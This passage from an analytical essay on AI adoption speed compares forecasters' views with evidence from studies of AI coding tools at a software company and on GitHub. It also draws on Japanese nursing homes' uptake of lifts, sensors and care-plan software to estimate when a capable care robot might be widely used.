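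The three views disagree most about what happens after AI can do a whole job. Patel expects little further delay, Amodei expects up to a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay to remain. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027* is hard to find. But Amodei's estimate is a middle ground on the narrower question of how long deployment takes, and it can be tested against data.

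### What AI did to software work

Software development is a favourable setting for AI because the tools are good, they need no storage space, and a programmer can start using one in minutes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within 12 months, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) accepted per engineer each month. The company paid for the tools and did not limit how much anyone used them.

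Output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. The announcement made little difference. To estimate the effect of the tools, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and by about 46% in total at April 2026 levels of use.

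The rest of the doubling came from changes that reached all the developers at once. Some of those changes, such as better models or automated code review, may also have been due to AI, so AI's total effect could be anywhere from 46% to the full doubling. The 46% figure is also uncertain, because developers chose how much to use the tools and more productive people may have used them more. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither result was clearly distinguishable from chance.

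The gains were also uneven. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Adoption raised output by 44% in sections of the code that the company had started since 2022. In older sections it raised output by only 12%, which could be due to chance.

Writing code faster created more work for reviewers. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to do. The company responded by handing much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of pull requests that the company later reversed did not rise, although this measure misses many kinds of defects.

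The Hug robot had a similar effect at the Sakura nursing home, where it made lifting easier but gave staff other work. The software company could cut back on that extra work because it can usually reverse a bad change to its code. A nursing home can't cut back as easily, because a resident's fall can't be undone.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) examines what happens between writing code and publishing a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

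| Outcome | Increase after adopting all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The researchers explain the shrinking gains by how poorly extra code substitutes for the human work that follows it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one could not replace the other at all. A simplified version of their model shows what this implies. Let $A$ be the amount of code, $H$ the human work of checking and releasing it, and $Y$ the finished output. If both count equally and start at 1, then

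$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26% unless people also do the later work faster or AI takes it over. The equal weights are illustrative, but the example shows why a very large gain in one task can have a small effect on the final product.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps were released, particularly in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study did not establish which, and it did not cover software that companies write for their own use.

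The software company's developers doubled their output in less than a year but not at once, which fits Amodei's view on speed best. The GitHub results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view on the size of the effect better. Patel could reply that people still check code only because AI can't yet check it well enough. The speed with which the company handed reviews to AI gives this some support, but the handover also required managers to accept less human checking. Neither study can separate the two explanations, and neither covers models released since the spring of 2026.

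### Does software avoid the problem?

Software takes up no floor space and costs little to supply to one more user. These advantages matter in care. Facilities that acquired record-keeping software have almost never abandoned it, and some already use generative AI to write up minutes, a task one person can do without changing anyone else's work.

But software can also stall when its value depends on other people using it. Japan's online system for exchanging care plans is a useful current test, although it is not AI. Few providers joined even when it was free, and membership grew quickly only after the government tied it to a subsidy for pay rises.

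An AI system that works across several organisations, for example by arranging a patient's move from hospital to a nursing home, could face the same problem. The care-plan system also shows that someone who controls the money can remove this kind of barrier within months if they want to. Slow adoption is therefore partly a policy choice, so the pace of adoption is hard to forecast from past speeds alone.

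A more ambitious objection is that advanced AI could redesign existing work instead of having to fit into it. It might plan a morning shift so that one robot could move 12 residents without keeping anyone waiting for breakfast. The software company did reorganise itself in this way to some extent. Managers who had written little code began to contribute more, and AI took over much of the reviewing. The larger gains in newer code also suggest that building something around AI is easier than adding AI to something old.

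In Japanese care, however, testing and adopting new designs has taken longer than devising them. SOMPO Care's proposal to run homes with fewer staff took more than two years to produce a rule change, and hardly any homes have used the new rule. An AI could have written the proposal in an afternoon, but homes would still have had to run trials with residents, and many managers would still have had little interest in operating with fewer staff.

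New companies might build care homes around AI from the start instead of persuading existing homes to change. Such competition often speeds up adoption, but fixed fees would weaken it here, because an efficient new home could not attract residents by charging less for their care.

### Which past cases resemble AI?

Japanese nursing homes are a poor base rate for AI adoption in general. The case became well known because the robots disappointed, and a forecast based on a case chosen for its bad outcome will be pessimistic. It also covers a single sector with fixed prices, staffing levels set by law and very frail residents, and few industries share all three.

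Adoption speeds have varied enormously even within this sector. The log odds of adoption grew by 0.18 a year for transfer aids and 0.29 for monitoring devices, but at a yearly rate of about 3.9 for the care-plan system once membership affected pay. Knowing that a technology is for Japanese care homes therefore does little to help predict how fast it will spread.

Comparisons within the sector are more useful, because the homes, managers and laws stay the same while the technology differs. They suggest several features that a forecaster could use to choose past cases for a particular use of AI:

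| | Transfer lift | Bed sensor | AI coding tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one worker start using it alone? | Rarely, because the home has to buy and store it | No, because the home has to install it | Yes, if the employer allows it |
| What work does it add? | Fetching, preparing and cleaning it | Answering false alarms | Checking more code |
| What happens if it fails? | A resident may be injured at once | Staff may find a problem late | The company can usually reverse the change |
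| Who gets the main benefit? | Workers and residents | The home, workers and residents | The company and its developers |

AI that drafts letters resembles the coding tool on most of these points. AI that sets drug doses without a doctor's approval is also software, but it resembles the lift on the most important point, because a mistake could injure someone before anybody noticed. So "software" and "robots" are poor reference classes by themselves.

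Older general-purpose technologies offer another comparison. The computers that firms bought between the 1970s and 1990s raised productivity only once the firms had also reorganised work and trained people. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk given to historians in November, argues that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, thinks that society now resists change more than it did during earlier technological revolutions, and that AI has given most people few tangible new goods. If so, even forecasts based on past technologies would predict AI adoption too early. But both of these views are judgements, not measurements of adoption speed, and the ten-month doubling at the software company is evidence that some workplaces can move much faster than they did with past technologies.

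### When would half of homes use a capable robot?

Past adoption speeds can turn a capability forecast into a rough deployment forecast. Suppose that in 2030 a company starts to sell a robot that can safely move a frail adult from bed to wheelchair. That date is not extreme. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to control robots well enough in 2027 to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Moving a frail person is much harder, and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

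The question is when half of residential facilities would use the robot on most days. More than half would have to own one, because some owners would use it rarely or give it up. About 89% of the facilities that have acquired monitoring devices use them almost every day, so ownership would have to reach 56% (0.5/0.89). For transfer aids the figure is about 65%, so ownership would have to reach 77%. If the log odds of ownership grow by $r$ a year, the time needed is

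$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln(\text{odds of ownership needed}) - \ln(\text{odds at the start})}{r}$$

The result also depends on how many facilities buy the robot at once, so the table uses starting shares of 5% and 1%:

| The robot spreads | Speed $r$ | Ownership needed | Half use it, if 5% own one in 2030 | Half use it, if 1% own one in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like transfer aids | 0.18 | 77% | 2053 | 2062 |
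| Like monitoring devices | 0.29 | 56% | 2041 | 2047 |
| Twice as fast as monitoring devices | 0.58 | 56% | 2036 | 2038 |

If a robot started in 5% of facilities and spread as fast as monitoring devices did, the log odds of use would have to rise by 3.20, from −2.94 to 0.26. At 0.29 a year, that would take 11 years. If only 30% of facilities ever wanted the robot, as may be true of today's transfer aids, its use would never reach half of all facilities.

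The assumed arrival date of 2030 matters less than how fast the robot spreads. If the robot arrived three years earlier, every date in the table would be three years earlier. If it spread as fast as a sensor instead of a lift, adoption would come 12 to 15 years earlier. In this example, the speed of adoption is a larger source of uncertainty than the date when systems become capable, which is the subject of much of the debate about AI timelines.

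The slowest row is probably too pessimistic for a robot that could work alone. Today's transfer aids often save no time, but such a robot could do the work of three to six full-time staff in a home with 90 residents. Most special nursing homes are short of workers, so many could use the saving without dismissing anyone. Three full-time workers cost about ¥12.5 million a year, so a home could spend up to about ¥60 million on robots and their upkeep over five years and break even. If a worker had to stand beside the robot during every transfer, most of this benefit would disappear and the slowest row would become plausible again.

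Adoption at the pace in the fastest row would probably require support from the insurance system. The health ministry tested monitoring devices for several years before it created the productivity add-on. If the usual three-year cycle continues, a robot that went on sale in 2030 would probably be too late for that year's fee revision, and the next regular one would be in 2033. For half of facilities to use the robot by 2035, the log odds of use would have to grow by 0.64 to 0.97 a year, two to three times as fast as for monitoring devices. The care-plan system spread faster than that, but homes could join it without buying a machine or letting one lift residents.

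Early sales would do little to narrow the range. Starting from 1%, ownership would reach about 2.4% after three years if the robot spread as fast as monitoring devices did, and 1.7% if it spread as fast as transfer aids. In a survey the size of the ministry's, with 2,565 residential facilities, that would be about 60 owners versus 44. A better early sign would be whether the first homes to buy the robot let it move residents without a worker in the room.
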